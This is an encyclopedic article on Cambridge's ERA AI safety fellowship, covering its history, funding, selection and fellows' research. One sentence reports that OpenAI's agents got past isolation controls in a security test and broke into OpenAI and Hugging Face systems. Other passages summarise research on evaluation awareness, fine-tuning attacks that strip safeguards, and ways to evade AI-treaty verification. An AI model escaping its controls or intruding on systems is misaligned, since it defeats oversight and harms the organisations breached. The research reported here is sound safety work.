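# The ERA fellowship in Cambridge and its origins in the Cambridge Existential Risks Initiative

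## From a student initiative to an AI safety organisation

ERA is a non-profit organisation in Cambridge, England, that pays people to spend about ten weeks on a research project about the risks of advanced AI. A mentor from outside the organisation advises each fellow on the research, and a research manager on ERA's staff follows the project and the fellow's career plans. The programme, now called the ERA:AI Fellowship, began in 2021 as a summer scheme covering several kinds of global catastrophe and has since changed its name twice. ERA says it has supported more than 200 researchers across all its programmes.

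The early fellowship dealt with existential risks, which are risks of human extinction or of a collapse that permanently destroys humanity's prospects. A pandemic that killed a tenth of the world's population would not be an existential catastrophe if civilisation recovered. People who work on these risks sort them into cause areas, such as AI, biosecurity, nuclear war and climate change, and until 2024 the fellowship divided its fellows and staff by cause area.

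Much of the programme's early money and audience came from effective altruism, a movement of people who try to work out how to do the most good with their time and resources. Cambridge also had the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER), a university centre that studies threats of human extinction and ways to reduce them.

Arguments about whether the fellowship works rely on an idea from effective altruism called counterfactual impact, which is the difference between what happened and what would have happened without the programme. If a fellow joins an AI research institute after the summer but would have got the same job anyway, the fellowship had no counterfactual impact on that appointment, however useful the fellow found the programme.

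Today's fellows work in one of three tracks. Technical AI safety is research on making AI systems behave as intended and testing whether they do. At ERA, this includes studying models' internal workings, testing for dangerous capabilities, and developing methods for controlling systems whose aims may differ from their operators'. AI governance covers the laws, institutions, company rules and international agreements that shape AI. Technical AI governance falls between the two and covers technical ways to measure, verify and enforce what AI rules require. For example, if a law puts extra duties on developers whose models pass some threshold of risk, drafting the law is governance, and working out how a regulator could tell that a model has passed the threshold is technical governance.

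### The Cambridge Existential Risks Initiative

The Cambridge Existential Risks Initiative (CERI) started in April 2021 as a project at the University of Cambridge to make existential risk better known and draw people into research on it. Its main activity was a summer research fellowship. Trinity College Cambridge's *Aspiring existential risk researchers complete summer fellowship programme* (2023) credits Nandini Shiralkar, then an engineering student at the college, with founding the fellowship during the pandemic. ERA's website gives 2021 as the year she founded ERA itself, but the name ERA dates from the end of 2022, so the earlier date makes sense only if the CERI years count as part of ERA's history.

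The first cohort had ten fellows, who took part for eight weeks in the summer of 2021. *May-August 2021*, a grant report of the Effective Altruism Infrastructure Fund (Daniel, Shlegeris and colleagues, 2021), records a grant of $50,450 to EA Cambridge, the local effective altruism group, to pay them, or about $5,000 each. The fund's managers had seen similar programmes at two other organisations and thought that such a summer could bring people up to date with the movement's thinking and let them test whether research suited them. Buck Shlegeris, who assessed the application, wrote that the programme had gone well "based on survey data and my rough sense of the fellows". The fund did not publish the survey, and Shlegeris's assessment is brief and comes from a sympathetic funder, though he was not part of the team that ran the programme.

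The next year, Open Philanthropy, a large American funder now called Coefficient Giving, recommended $509,543 for CERI's summer programme, about ten times the 2021 grant. *Cambridge Existential Risk Initiative — Summer Research Program*, an entry in Longterm Wiki's independent catalogue of grants, dates the award to March 2022. Open Philanthropy had invited applications for projects that would enlarge "the community of people motivated to improve the long-term future", so it was paying to recruit people to the field at least as much as for research papers.

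By then CERI had grown to include several projects. Students ran some of them on their own, including an introductory course on existential risks, while a team of students and full-time organisers ran the fellowship. More than 60% of the 2022 fellows were undergraduates.

### The spin-off

In December 2022 Shiralkar announced that the fellowship would leave CERI and continue under a new non-profit project, the Existential Risk Alliance (ERA). CERI would go back to being a university student group with local activities. ERA said that a separate body could concentrate on the fellowship and tailor its programme and support to it. The team chose a new name because it was tired of explaining how CERI differed from the similarly named CHERI in Switzerland, SERI at Stanford and BERI in Berkeley. It also hoped that a different name would help it reach new people.

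A commenter on the announcement wanted to keep "Cambridge" in the title for its prestige, which they said effective altruists "tend to underrate", and thought this mattered more than avoiding some confusion. ERA replied that the team might one day want to run a similar programme in another city, and that the 2023 round would be called the ERA Cambridge Fellowship anyway. Applications for 2027 are for the "Cambridge ERA:AI Fellowship", and all the rounds ERA has announced since the split have been in Cambridge, though it has organised conferences in London and Las Vegas.

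In its first year, ERA was independent of CERI but relied on the legal standing of its fiscal sponsor, Rethink Priorities, a research organisation that also helps new projects get started. A fiscal sponsor can receive grants on a project's behalf, employ its staff, keep its accounts and deal with tax and visas. In a testimonial for Rethink Priorities' *Special Projects*, Shiralkar credited the arrangement with freeing her team to run 34 events and meet every fellow weekly.

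The 2023 fellowship, the first under the new name, brought 31 fellows to Cambridge. ERA (2023) divided their work into AI safety, biosecurity, climate, nuclear risk and a "misc and meta" category for work that crossed these areas. Each category had its own research manager. Shiralkar was executive director, and Moritz von Knebel, who also managed the AI governance fellows, was associate director. ERA reported a total of more than 60 fellows over the three summers from 2021 to 2023.

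The sponsorship has since ended. Rethink Priorities, on a page describing its position in early 2024, lists ERA as a former member of its programme and "now an independent nonprofit organization". ERA also calls itself a non-profit, though its legal form is harder to establish. ERA's *Privacy & Data Protection Policy* treats ERA as responsible in its own right for the personal data it holds, and mentions directors and "charitable activities", but it gives no company or charity number, so it is not evidence that ERA is a registered charity.

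### Grants from 2021 to 2025

Open Philanthropy has remained the main known funder, though it has lowered the published figures for two of the grants. It first announced the January 2023 award, for that year's fellowship, as £815,760 and later restated it as £661,720, a reduction of 19%. The next award, for the 2024 programme, appears as £809,000 in *Existential Risk Alliance*, a grant page from Good Ventures, the foundation that pays for much of Open Philanthropy's giving. Longterm Wiki's *Existential Risk Alliance — Cambridge AI Fellowship* reproduces a revised text with £611,738, which is 24% lower, and Open Philanthropy's own list of grants has the matching dollar figure. Both revised texts note that the amount changed in April 2025, but neither gives a reason.

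The largest grant came afterwards. Open Philanthropy's *ERA AI Fellowships 2025* records £1,876,458 for two fellowship programmes and a conference on technical AI governance.

| Award | Purpose | Amount first published | Revised amount |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summer 2021 (Effective Altruism Infrastructure Fund) | Ten CERI fellows | $50,450 | |
| March 2022 (Open Philanthropy) | CERI summer programme | $509,543 | |
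| January 2023 (Open Philanthropy) | ERA Cambridge Fellowship | £815,760 ($1,014,116) | £661,720 ($822,620) |
| January 2024 (Open Philanthropy) | Fellowship on AI only | £809,000 ($1,015,101) | £611,738 ($767,585) |
| 2025 (Open Philanthropy) | Two fellowship programmes and a conference | £1,876,458 ($2,344,072) | |

With the revised figures, Open Philanthropy's four grants total about $4.4 million, and the 2025 grant makes up more than half of that. ERA ran one summer fellowship in 2025 and planned at least two for 2026, so some of the 2025 grant probably paid for work in 2026.

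### The decision to take only AI projects

In March 2024 ERA opened applications for a summer fellowship limited to projects on AI safety and governance. Its earlier summer fellowships had covered the whole range of existential risks. In a note on the announcement, ERA explained that it wanted to direct its resources towards "an increasingly capable emerging technology", and it referred anyone interested in other risks to a summer fellowship at the University of Chicago.

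Von Knebel, who had left ERA by then, asked in the comments what had changed, since AI had already fitted that description in 2023. The three people in the short exchange that followed, two of whom had managed fellows, were unusually frank about how such a programme should choose its field.

ERA first cited its location. Cambridge had strong AI researchers, and the fellowship had two partners there: the Krueger AI Safety Lab, in the engineering department, and the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence. ERA's office also housed the Cambridge AI Safety Hub and several independent projects, which made it easier to find mentors and research managers. Von Knebel replied that most of this had been in place for years and so could not explain a change in 2024. He added that the same reasoning would favour a broad programme, because CSER, which was interested in every kind of extreme risk,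 was also nearby.

The former research manager for climate change, who had also been a fellow, went further and argued that ERA had misunderstood what was special about Cambridge. London probably had more people working on AI governance, but in Cambridge people who studied different risks were used to collaborating. Fellows had told the team that they valued this mixture, and events on subjects other than AI had drawn good audiences from every cause area. ERA showed that AI fellows would find good mentors in Cambridge, but did not address whether they would do better without biosecurity and climate researchers alongside them.

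ERA put more weight on what its alumni had done. Of the six alumni whose stories it chose to feature on its website, four had continued with AI safety projects. Six selected stories cannot show which cause area had the better success rate, and both former managers distrusted the comparison. Von Knebel recalled that there had been many more AI fellows and that they had been significantly more senior on average, some with several years of work behind them. AI had also had more new openings in the previous year than nuclear or climate work. The climate manager said the programme had only ever had seven climate fellows, five of them in the summer just past, and perhaps three had been available for work for more than three months. In one of the other cause areas, 75% of the 2022 fellows had since found jobs or PhD places on AI risk, about the same rate as among that year's AI fellows. The manager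 did not say how many people that was, and in a cohort of this size it could be three out of four.

ERA had partly conceded this in advance. It wrote that the alumni stories gave little information about fellows in other fields, and concluded from them only that people early in their careers could have an impact more easily in AI organisations than in long-established fields such as nuclear policy or climate change. The climate manager largely agreed, saying that AI safety and governance had more junior posts that clearly bore on existential risk, and that this was a real reason to specialise.

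But when jobs are plentiful, it is also harder to credit the fellowship for the people who fill them. The climate manager argued that many AI fellows might have found such posts anyway, and knew of rejected applicants who had done something similar. Or a fellow might have beaten another candidate who was only slightly worse. Fellows in some of the other cause areas had less background in existential risk when they arrived, so the programme might have changed their paths more, though with less predictable results. The climate manager still thought that the balance favoured the switch, "but by no margin am I sure of this".

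ERA posted only once in the thread, before the two managers had set out their objections in full. Its reply only partly addresses the unequal comparison between cause areas, because its final argument rests on the supply of jobs and not on the merit of the fellows. It leaves open why the change came in 2024, what the fellowship would lose without its mixed cohort, and how much counterfactual impact the fellowship has. The last question is the most serious, because the strongest argument for specialising in AI is also the reason to doubt how much ERA contributed to each placement. Von Knebel also asked whether ERA, whose initials had stood for "Existential Risk Alliance", would publish a new theory of change, an account of how its activities lead to the effect it wants. He got no answer in the thread.

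Nobody in the exchange mentioned funding. Good Ventures dates the grant for the AI-only programme to January 2024, two months before the announcement, but Open Philanthropy later described it as support from April. If January is right, ERA had chosen its new scope and found a funder for it before inviting applications. This does not show that the funder asked for the change.

### From one fellowship to several programmes

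ERA kept this narrower scope. For 2025 it restated its mission as reducing the probability of "catastrophic outcomes caused by AI", whereas in 2022 it had referred to existential catastrophe in general. It recruited fellows into the three tracks it still uses, and also held a Technical AI Governance Forum in London that year. ERA's *Join the Team* (2025), a recruitment document from September, set out plans for at least two rounds of the main fellowship in 2026 and a separate programme on AI and biology.

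Those plans went ahead, and ERA added a winter cohort to the summer one. *Fellowship (Winter 2026)*, a listing on an effective altruism jobs board, gives its dates as 2 February to 27 March 2026, still the old length of eight weeks. The summer round lasted ten weeks, from 6 July to 11 September. ERA's *Frequently Asked Questions* gives a target of 30 to 35 fellows for the winter 2027 round, which runs from 18 January to 26 March. That is about the size of the whole 2023 cohort.

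ERA dropped biosecurity in 2024 but later set up an AIxBiosecurity fellowship with the Cambridge Biosecurity Hub, for people who study biological threats that advances in AI could make worse. ERA's *Announcing the AIxBiosecurity Research Fellowship* describes work on both technical safeguards and policy. ERA planned an eight-week first round for January 2026. A second, ten-week round began on 6 July, according to EBRC's *Internship at Cambridge Biosecurity Hub*. ERA has not brought back nuclear war or climate change as separate fields.

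ERA's newest programme is the Frontier AI Security Residency, or FASR. Its residents work on cybersecurity, computer hardware and verification, meaning ways to check whether a data centre is complying with an agreement about AI. Applications closed on 29 July 2026. The advertisement on the effective altruism *Opportunities Board* doesn't give programme dates or the number of places. However, ERA lists six research managers for the residency, compared with seven for the main fellowship and three for AI and biosecurity, so the residency is unlikely to be small.

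ERA's *Careers*, from late 2026, describes growth from one annual fellowship in 2025 to more than five programmes a year. ERA's running total of people supported has also risen quickly, from "over 120" in September 2025, a figure that included conferences, to 200 or more now, and it can no longer be used as a count of fellows.

In its call for the 2027 round, ERA justified the pace by saying that the next two to three years could be critical for reducing the risks from AI. It cited a July 2026 incident in which OpenAI's agents got past their isolation controls during a security test and broke into systems at OpenAI and at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. ERA also thinks that too few people can work across the technical and policy sides of such problems.

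## How fellows are chosen, paid and mentored

ERA announced the winter 2027 round of its main fellowship on 31 August 2026 and closed applications on 13 September. The only formal requirement was to be 18 by the first day. According to ERA's *About the Fellowship*, the first stage consists mainly of short essay questions and should take about two hours. ERA tells applicants that it values "reasoning transparency and epistemic humility above all else", so it looks at how they reach conclusions and whether they recognise the limits of their knowledge. Research experience helps but is not essential. ERA does not consider joint applications, but accepted fellows can ask to work in a team.

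ERA planned to interview roughly the top 20% of applicants in late September. The strongest of them would have a second, shorter interview in early October, while ERA contacted their references. In 2024 there was only one interview, and ERA first mentioned a second in its call for summer 2025. Staff read applications as they come in, and ERA (2026) encouraged people to apply early because it makes offers as soon as it finds suitable candidates. Each of the three tracks usually has 8 to 12 fellows.

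ERA's *Hiring Retrospective* (2023) gives the fullest account of how staff choose between applicants. It covers the first round after the split from CERI, when ERA received 631 applications from 556 people, some of whom applied in more than one cause area. AI governance attracted the most applications (167) and nuclear risk the fewest (51). Staff gave little weight to CVs and relied on written answers about motivation, reasoning, experience and the applicant's subject. They then interviewed 80 people for about half an hour each, asking everyone in a cause area the same questions. The final ranking weighted the written application and the interview 5 to 3. Scores were not comparable across cause areas, so staff used their own judgement to decide how many places each area got. They had planned for about 20 fellows but accepted 31, making room by letting some work remotely.

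ERA thought the interviews were worthwhile because they changed the order of the candidates considerably. If interview scores had closely matched the scores for written answers, it could have skipped the interviews. A commenter replied that this comparison was misleading because of range restriction. Everyone interviewed had already done well on the form, and two sets of scores will match less closely in such a similar group than among all the applicants. The weak match is therefore poor evidence that the interviews measured anything new. The change in order is also an improvement only if interviews help to predict who will do good research, which ERA did not report testing.

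ERA also decided not to ask applicants what they would do with their summer if rejected, because the question would give them a reason to make their alternatives sound worse. It recognised that favouring people without good alternatives might increase its counterfactual impact. But without that information, it had to choose on ability and motivation, and the most able applicants are probably also the most likely to find something similar elsewhere.

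The fellowship now takes more experienced people than it used to. Most of the 2022 fellows were undergraduates, and in 2023 ERA judged several applicants overqualified. Today it invites researchers at any career stage, along with professionals from fields such as law and security. ERA's *Our Summer 2025 Fellows* has biographies of 30 people, only three of them current undergraduates. The others include a former American diplomat and a data analyst who had spent 13 years at Meta.

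### The dispute over long applications

When ERA announced its split from CERI in December 2022, a commenter asked it to change the application form. CERI had received 650 applications for 24 places that year, and the commenter remembered the form taking a long time. They knew people who had spent more than five hours on applications to this and similar fellowships and never learned what their applications lacked. They proposed a short first stage to filter out the weakest applications. If the bottom fifth, about 130 people, each spent 20 minutes instead of an hour, they would save 87 hours in total. The commenter also thought it a real loss that people who narrowly missed a place got no feedback.

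A former CERI fellow disagreed, writing that turning a vague idea into a proposal had been valuable in itself. They would have thought the time well spent even without a place, but admitted that getting one might have biased them. They agreed about feedback but thought that giving it to everyone would take one person a few hundred hours. ERA replied that CERI had considered a shorter form but chose one that would help applicants explore the field and organise their thoughts about existential risk. Several applicants had said they learned something from it.

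This is a reasonable defence of asking for a research proposal, but the evidence for it is thin. ERA did not say how many applicants "several" meant, or whether it had rejected any of them. In the next round, ERA asked applicants to spend no more than two hours on the form, but the 17 fellows who answered a survey had spent 6.8 hours on average, and one had spent 20. Nine of them found the form slightly too long, and eight found it about right. ERA called the two-hour limit unrealistic and "a mistake on our end".

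All 17 had won a place, so they had more reason than most applicants to think the effort worthwhile, and they may also have spent longer on the form. But even at two hours each, the 600 unsuccessful applications in 2023 would have taken about 1,200 hours, many times the saving the commenter calculated for the weakest fifth.

Feedback to rejected applicants improved a little. In 2023, ERA gave feedback to between 19 and 23 people who asked for it, out of more than 500 it rejected. One organiser recalled that ERA told rejected interviewees they could ask for feedback but did not tell people rejected on the written application. Some applicants thought ERA had not replied, because the rejection email contained so many links to other opportunities that it went to spam.

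ERA said in 2023 that it would probably shorten the form slightly and might add another stage. It has since added the second interview. It again estimates that the essays take two hours, but it has not published a new survey of how long they take. When ERA recruited its own staff in September 2025, it first asked only for a CV or LinkedIn profile and a few short answers, to "respect candidates' time". The commenter had proposed something similar for fellows.

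### Pay and lodging

The table compares the rounds. ERA usually states pay as an annual salary, so the amounts for 2023 to winter 2026 are eight weeks' worth of that salary.

| Round | Length | Fellows | Applications | Pay for the round | Free lodging |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 8 weeks | 10 | | about $5,000 | |
| 2022 | 10 weeks | 24 | about 650 | £5,600 | Yes |
| 2023 | 8 weeks | 31 | 631 | £4,800 | Yes |
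| 2024 | 8 weeks | | | £5,250 | Yes |
| Summer 2025 | 8 weeks | 30 | | £5,250 | Yes |
| Winter 2026 | 8 weeks | | | £5,250 | Yes |
| Summer 2026 | 10 weeks | | | Salary | |
| Winter 2027 | 10 weeks | 30–35 planned | | £10,000 | No |

Just under 4% of applications succeeded in 2022 and about 5% in 2023. The 2023 rate is closer to 6% if people who applied in several cause areas are counted only once.

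In 2022 CERI paid fellows a flat stipend and housed them in a Cambridge college. ERA switched to a salary in 2023, at a rate of £31,200 a year. It raised this to £34,125 for 2024, when fellows lived at Emmanuel College, and offered the same terms in 2025. Mansoura University's *The Cambridge ERA:AI Fellowship (Winter 2026)*, a notice for students in Egypt, lists the same salary and free accommodation. Opportunities for Youth's *Cambridge ERA:AI Research Fellowship 2026 in the UK* (2026) advertised the following summer's round as fully funded, with a salary.

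The stipend for winter 2027 is much higher, but fellows have to find and pay for their own housing. In August 2026 ERA still promised on its home page to cover lodging, though that promise is probably left over from earlier years. In its answers to applicants' questions, which are newer and refer specifically to the January round, ERA says that it neither provides nor guarantees accommodation and that it set the stipend with housing costs in mind. The announcement of the round does not list lodging among the benefits either.

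The rise is therefore smaller than it looks. The old salary came to about £656 a week plus a room, and the new stipend is £1,000 a week without one. Before tax, a fellow who finds a room for less than about £344 a week is better off than under the old terms. ERA also pays for visas, travel to and from Cambridge, and meals during working hours, and provides a desk and a computing budget. Fellows have to take leave from their jobs or arrange a break from their studies.

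### Mentors and research managers

ERA finds a mentor for each fellow only after offering them a place. A research manager asks about the fellow's background, goals and ideas, helps narrow these down to a project, and then looks for someone with the right expertise. Fellows can suggest people they know, but the manager makes the final choice and ERA does not guarantee a particular mentor. In 2023 ERA also sent prospective mentors a list of fellows with similar interests and asked whether they wanted to work with any of them.

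In a weekly call of about an hour, the mentor comments on the research, points the fellow to useful work and may introduce possible collaborators. ERA considers mentors the best people to advise on where and when to publish. CERI's *Mentor Interest Form for the Cambridge Existential Risks Initiative Summer Research Fellowship* offered mentors £40 an hour in 2022, and ERA kept that rate in 2023. At one hour a week, a mentor would have cost ERA £320 per fellow that summer.

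ERA's *2024 Mentors* lists 16 people. Josh Clymer worked at METR, which tests AI models for dangerous capabilities, and Robert Kirk worked at the British government's AI Safety Institute, now the AI Security Institute. Gabriel Weil taught law at Touro University, and Robert Thomas was a retired vice admiral who had commanded the US Seventh Fleet. Five of the 16, including Kirk, were still doing PhDs. The 2023 mentors included S. J. Beard of CSER and Christopher Byrd of the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, as well as Herbie Bradley, a Cambridge PhD student who had helped run the 2022 fellowship. ERA says the current programme's mentors come from organisations such as the AI Security Institute, RAND, Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic.

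Research managers read applications and help choose the fellows, then meet each of their fellows every week to agree on goals and resolve whatever is holding up the work. They also comment on the research when they know the subject. ERA estimated that in 2023 the weekly meeting and its preparation took an hour and a half per fellow, and that reading drafts, discussing careers and chatting around the office could take up to three more hours.

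Trinity College Cambridge counted seven research managers in 2023, or one for every four or five fellows. By December 2026 ERA had 16, but only seven were on the main fellowship. If all seven work on the winter round, the ratio will be about the same as in 2023, though they may not all be full-time. In its September 2025 job advertisements, ERA offered contracts of as little as ten hours a week and asked managers to oversee up to 15 projects each. At the 2023 rates, 15 fellows would take 22 to 68 hours a week, so a manager with that many could not give them all as much time as some fellows got in 2023.

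Some of the 2023 fellows thought their managers were too junior. ERA accepted that this might have made parts of the programme feel less professional, citing urgent last-minute messages and the lack of a standard way to approach mentors. It was not sure that more senior people would have wanted the job. In its 2025 advertisements, ERA asked for a strong background in AI safety and offered the equivalent of £62,000 to £75,000 a year.

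### The ten weeks and afterwards

The timetable ERA published in 2023 is the best record of what fellows have to produce and when. By the end of the first week, fellows handed in an abstract that included a theory of change for their project. They presented their progress in week five. In the eighth and last week, they presented their results at a symposium and submitted a final piece of work.

ERA's fellows must still finish by presenting at a research symposium and submitting written work, such as a policy brief, a technical report or documented code. ERA's current description of the programme does not mention the abstract or the midpoint presentation from that timetable. ERA may have kept both, but their dates must have changed because the programme now lasts ten weeks.

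Fellows spend part of their time in talks and workshops. The 2023 programme opened with two days of sessions on the study of existential risk and practical matters such as how to do a literature review. In the third week, ERA took fellows to Oxford to meet researchers. Fellows' most common complaint about the events was late notice, and many wanted more training in the research skills their projects needed. ERA had tried to provide this but thought it had done so "rather unsuccessfully", partly because a mathematical project on AI and a study of treaties share so few methods. In 2025 it hosted more than 30 speakers and 15 workshops in eight weeks, and held a policy event at the House of Lords.

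ERA offers the fellows it considers its best a full-time, funded position as a research scholar for at least six months, so that they can continue their work. Elsewhere on its website, it mentions only short extensions "in select cases", which may or may not be funded. ERA does not give the number of scholars or their pay.

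## What fellows have researched and published

CERI in 2022 and ERA in the summer of 2026 each had 24 fellows, but the two cohorts worked on very different topics. CERI listed 19 talks by 21 of its fellows for its 2022 closing symposium. Six were about AI, four about biological risks, four about nuclear war and two about extreme climate change. The other three were about the governance of space, the interests of future generations in politics, and cooperation and conflict between AI systems.

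Hanna Pálya and Oscar Delaney studied companies that make DNA to order and could unknowingly supply someone trying to recreate a disease such as smallpox. According to CSER, where their mentor worked, they compared two ways of screening orders: checking them against a list of dangerous sequences, and using machine learning to predict what a sequence does. They wrote a policy briefing and began an academic review. Peter Rautenbach studied how the technical flaws of machine learning could cause false alarms in nuclear early-warning systems. Kirke Joamets tried to estimate the risk to the world's food from "super pest outbreaks".

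All the fellows in ERA's *Our Summer 2026 Fellows* worked on AI: seven in technical safety, eight in technical governance and nine in governance. In "Hidden-State Decoding of Evaluation Awareness", Nicholas Grabar looked in models' internal activity for signs that they recognised a test without mentioning it. Joshua Obayomi asked "Does Reinforcement Learning Lower the Costs of Distributed Training?" If developers can train a model across many small sites, a treaty that restricts large data centres becomes easier to evade. Darryl Slabe, who has worked as a criminal prosecutor, wrote about corporate criminal liability. The tracks are loosely defined; for example, ERA put a project on British labour policy under technical governance. Other fellows over the years have studied jailbreaks and methods of controlling untrustworthy models.

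After ERA narrowed its scope in 2024, some fellows still worked on biological risk where it overlapped with AI, and one of the most substantial papers by a fellow is on this subject.

### Keeping dangerous biology out of training data

Anyone can download an open-weight model and change it. Developers usually add safeguards near the end of training, and attackers can remove them with a few hundred steps of fine-tuning, which is further training on text of their choice. In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), O'Brien, Casper and colleagues asked whether a model would be harder to misuse if it had been trained without dangerous material.

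The researchers used a language model to extract key terms from 24,453 documents on biology that could be relevant to weapons, then searched their training data for those terms. About 8% of the training documents contained enough of them to be flagged. The team could discard all the flagged documents or use a small classifier, trained partly on examples labelled by experts, to decide which were really a problem. The classifier used less than 1% of the computing power needed for training. The team then trained several models of 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, some on filtered data and some on unfiltered data.

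A model could do well on the standard multiple-choice test without knowing the subject, because always picking the longest of the four answers scored 46%, when guessing would score 25%. The team therefore removed questions that other models could answer from the choices alone, and tried a format in which the model rated each answer without seeing the others. The filtered models did no better than chance in that format, and their general knowledge showed no apparent loss. They also withstood up to 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on 300 million tokens (word fragments) of the biological text, more than ten times as much as earlier safeguards withstood. Even fine-tuning on harmless encyclopedia articles quickly undid circuit breaking, a rival method that scrambles a model's internal processing of dangerous topics, but it did not give the filtered models the missing knowledge.

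However, the filtered models could still use dangerous information if someone gave it to them, as a search tool might. Adding circuit breaking helped with this, but no combination of defences worked against an attacker who both fine-tuned the model and supplied documents. An attacker who can run 10,000 steps of fine-tuning can also probably run more, though O'Brien and colleagues replied that the expensive part would be good data, since the research dataset and tests they borrowed had cost over $200,000 to make. Their models were also small and weaker than others of their size, and the test measured relatively harmless knowledge as a proxy for dangerous knowledge.

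Kyle O'Brien, the ERA fellow, led the filtering and training and wrote much of the paper. Stephen Casper led the attacks, and Stella Biderman had the original idea. O'Brien was at EleutherAI, a non-profit research group, and seven of the ten researchers were at the UK's AI Security Institute. According to the acknowledgements, the fellowship "partially supported" O'Brien financially. A 2025 fellow quoted in ERA's *Alumni outcomes* credits ERA with much more, "a big counterfactual impact on Deep Ignorance and our dissemination strategy", but explains only the effect on dissemination, saying that advice from a research manager, speakers and other fellows led them to concentrate on showing the work to people at frontier companies. ERA is also more likely to have influenced dissemination than the research itself. The summer fellowship lasted eight weeks and the paper came out in August, so the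 team had probably done most of the experiments before the fellowship began.

ERA had other connections to the project. The acknowledgements name Peter Gebauer and Cameron Tice, whom ERA lists as former research managers, and Jai Patel, a 2024 fellow who coordinated the collaboration between EleutherAI and the institute. Robert Kirk, one of the researchers, was an ERA mentor in 2024. The field is small, so O'Brien might have met all of them without ERA.

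### A game for testing cooperation

Gabriel Mukobi, a 2023 fellow, studied whether language models can cooperate when their interests partly conflict. Researchers had already used the board game Diplomacy to study negotiation between AI systems. In the ordinary game, seven players fight over supply centres on a map of Europe, and the first to hold 18 wins. One player's gain is always another's loss, so skilled players need to deceive and betray. *Welfare Diplomacy* (Mukobi, Erlebach and colleagues, 2023) changed the rules so that players could benefit from peace. Each year, players earn welfare points equal to their supply centres minus their military units, so a player with five centres and two units earns three points. The game ends after a fixed number of years with no single winner, and each player tries to collect as many points as possible.

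Disarming therefore earns points but makes a player more likely to be attacked. The team proved that, on a simplified board with at least six players, general disarmament can be a Nash equilibrium if players will seize the territory of anyone who cheats. In a Nash equilibrium, no player gains by changing strategy alone. Disarming earlier leaves everyone better off. The equilibrium fails only if players disarm two years before the end, when a cheat still has time to profit and the others have too little time to retaliate.

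In the experiments, copies of the same model played all seven countries for ten years, with three rounds of messages before each turn. The team scored each game by the geometric mean of the players' points per year:

(u₁ × u₂ × … × u₇)^(1/7)

This score drops to zero if even one player ends with nothing, so a model could not do well by letting some countries prosper at the expense of others. GPT-4 did best, and it and Claude 2.0 beat players that moved at random. Many of the other models did not, so the paper's finding of "high social welfare" applies only to the strongest models of the time.

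Even GPT-4 was easy to exploit. The team built a player that behaved peacefully until the others had disarmed or three game years had passed, then switched to a program trained to conquer in ordinary Diplomacy, and finally disarmed to collect points. A single such player could profit at the others' expense, and its victims kept attributing peaceful motives to it long after it had started attacking. The evidence is thin, though, because cost limited the team to five games per condition, and it ran only one game for each set of exploiters.

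Developers have since replaced all of the models, so these scores are out of date. The game is still usable because the team published the code. Mukobi is the paper's first author, and the ERA fellowship funded him during the work, according to the acknowledgements. The wider subject has stayed on ERA's programme, and one of the summer 2026 fellows studied how misalignment compounds in groups of AI systems.

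### Advice on international rules

Claire Dennis, another 2023 fellow, co-wrote *Towards a UN Role in Governing Foundation Artificial Intelligence Models* (Hausenloy and Dennis, 2023), on what the UN could usefully do about general-purpose models such as GPT-4. She and Hausenloy compared proposals for new international bodies with existing ones and concluded that none could simply be copied. They argued that the UN was badly placed to act as a technical regulator because a few companies, mostly American, had most of the expertise and computing power. It would do better to build agreement on norms and give less powerful countries a voice. Their eight recommendations to the UN's new advisory body on AI included consulting countries on how much global risk from AI was acceptable and calling for a halt to dangerous research. The paper is a policy argument with no new data, and the United Nations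 University published it as a working paper without peer review.

The UN has since moved in a similar direction. AEI's *Towards Consensus on AI Science and Governance* (2025), an article from an American think tank, reports that member states launched a scientific panel and a Global Dialogue on AI Governance in September 2025, after the advisory body had recommended both. The panel was due to present its first assessment to governments in Geneva in July 2026, according to PassBlue's *The UN Is Looking at AI From the Wrong Side* (2026), an essay that criticises the UN for neglecting oversight of how AI is used in diplomacy, its own field. These bodies are close to what Hausenloy and Dennis proposed, but many people were making proposals to the UN at the time, so the resemblance is not evidence that their paper had any influence. The paper is also less closely connected to ERA than *Welfare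 Diplomacy* is. Its title page gives Dennis's affiliation as Princeton University, and the connection to her fellowship comes from ERA's profile of her.

A year later, Tom Reed and Jack Miller worked on the more technical problem of how countries can check whether others are keeping an agreement to limit AI. Countries are unlikely to sign one without such checks. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) draws on a review of research on AI and arms control and on informal interviews with experts. It describes ten ways to detect secret data centres and forbidden training runs, such as those that use more than an agreed amount of computation. For each method, it gives a precedent from another field and a way to evade it.

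| What the method requires | Methods | Examples of evasion |
|---|---|---|
| No permission from the suspected country | Satellite and infrared images, whistleblowers, energy monitoring, customs data, financial intelligence | Building underground, placing a data centre in a power plant, using shell companies |
| The country's consent to inspections | Visits to data centres, chip factories and AI developers | Hiding hardware or code, altering logs |
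| Rules on how chips are made | Chips that reveal their location or report forbidden use | Faking a location, modifying the chip's built-in software |

Countries have accepted intrusive checks before. The New START treaty between the United States and Russia provided for 18 inspections a year. Nvidia has also sold graphics chips that could detect when they were mining the cryptocurrency Ethereum. But counting warheads is easier than working out what a data centre has been computing, and inspectors would probably need chips that log their activity. Many advanced chips without such features are already in use. Wasil and colleagues described their survey as a first step and left out how to punish violations and how to monitor the use of finished models.

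Other researchers soon went further than the fellows. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) found that many of the ideal technical solutions were not yet feasible, but that physical access, such as inspections, could often substitute for them. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) draws on 18 expert interviews and assesses each mechanism for effectiveness, false alarms, confidentiality, security, speed and cost, which the fellows' survey had not done systematically. The fellows did not start this line of research, and they told readers that researchers at RAND were already preparing a more detailed report.

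The verification paper lists the ERA fellowship as an affiliation for Akash Wasil, Reed and Miller. ERA's *Our Fellows*, which lists the 2024 cohort, includes Reed and Miller but not Wasil, and describes other projects for both. Reed was trying to make language models more faithful by having them run code, and Miller was studying how such models make ethical decisions. The paper was therefore probably a side project. ERA says that several fellows take on such group projects once they are in Cambridge.

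### Access to companies' models

More recent fellows have studied what outsiders can find out about AI companies' models. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI asks companies to give external evaluators "appropriate" access but does not explain what that means in practice. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) tried to make the term more precise in *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations*. They reviewed companies' published evaluations, existing standards and research, and distinguished three things evaluators need: access to the model, information about it, and time. Apollo Research and the AI Security Institute, for instance, had less than a week to test Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5.

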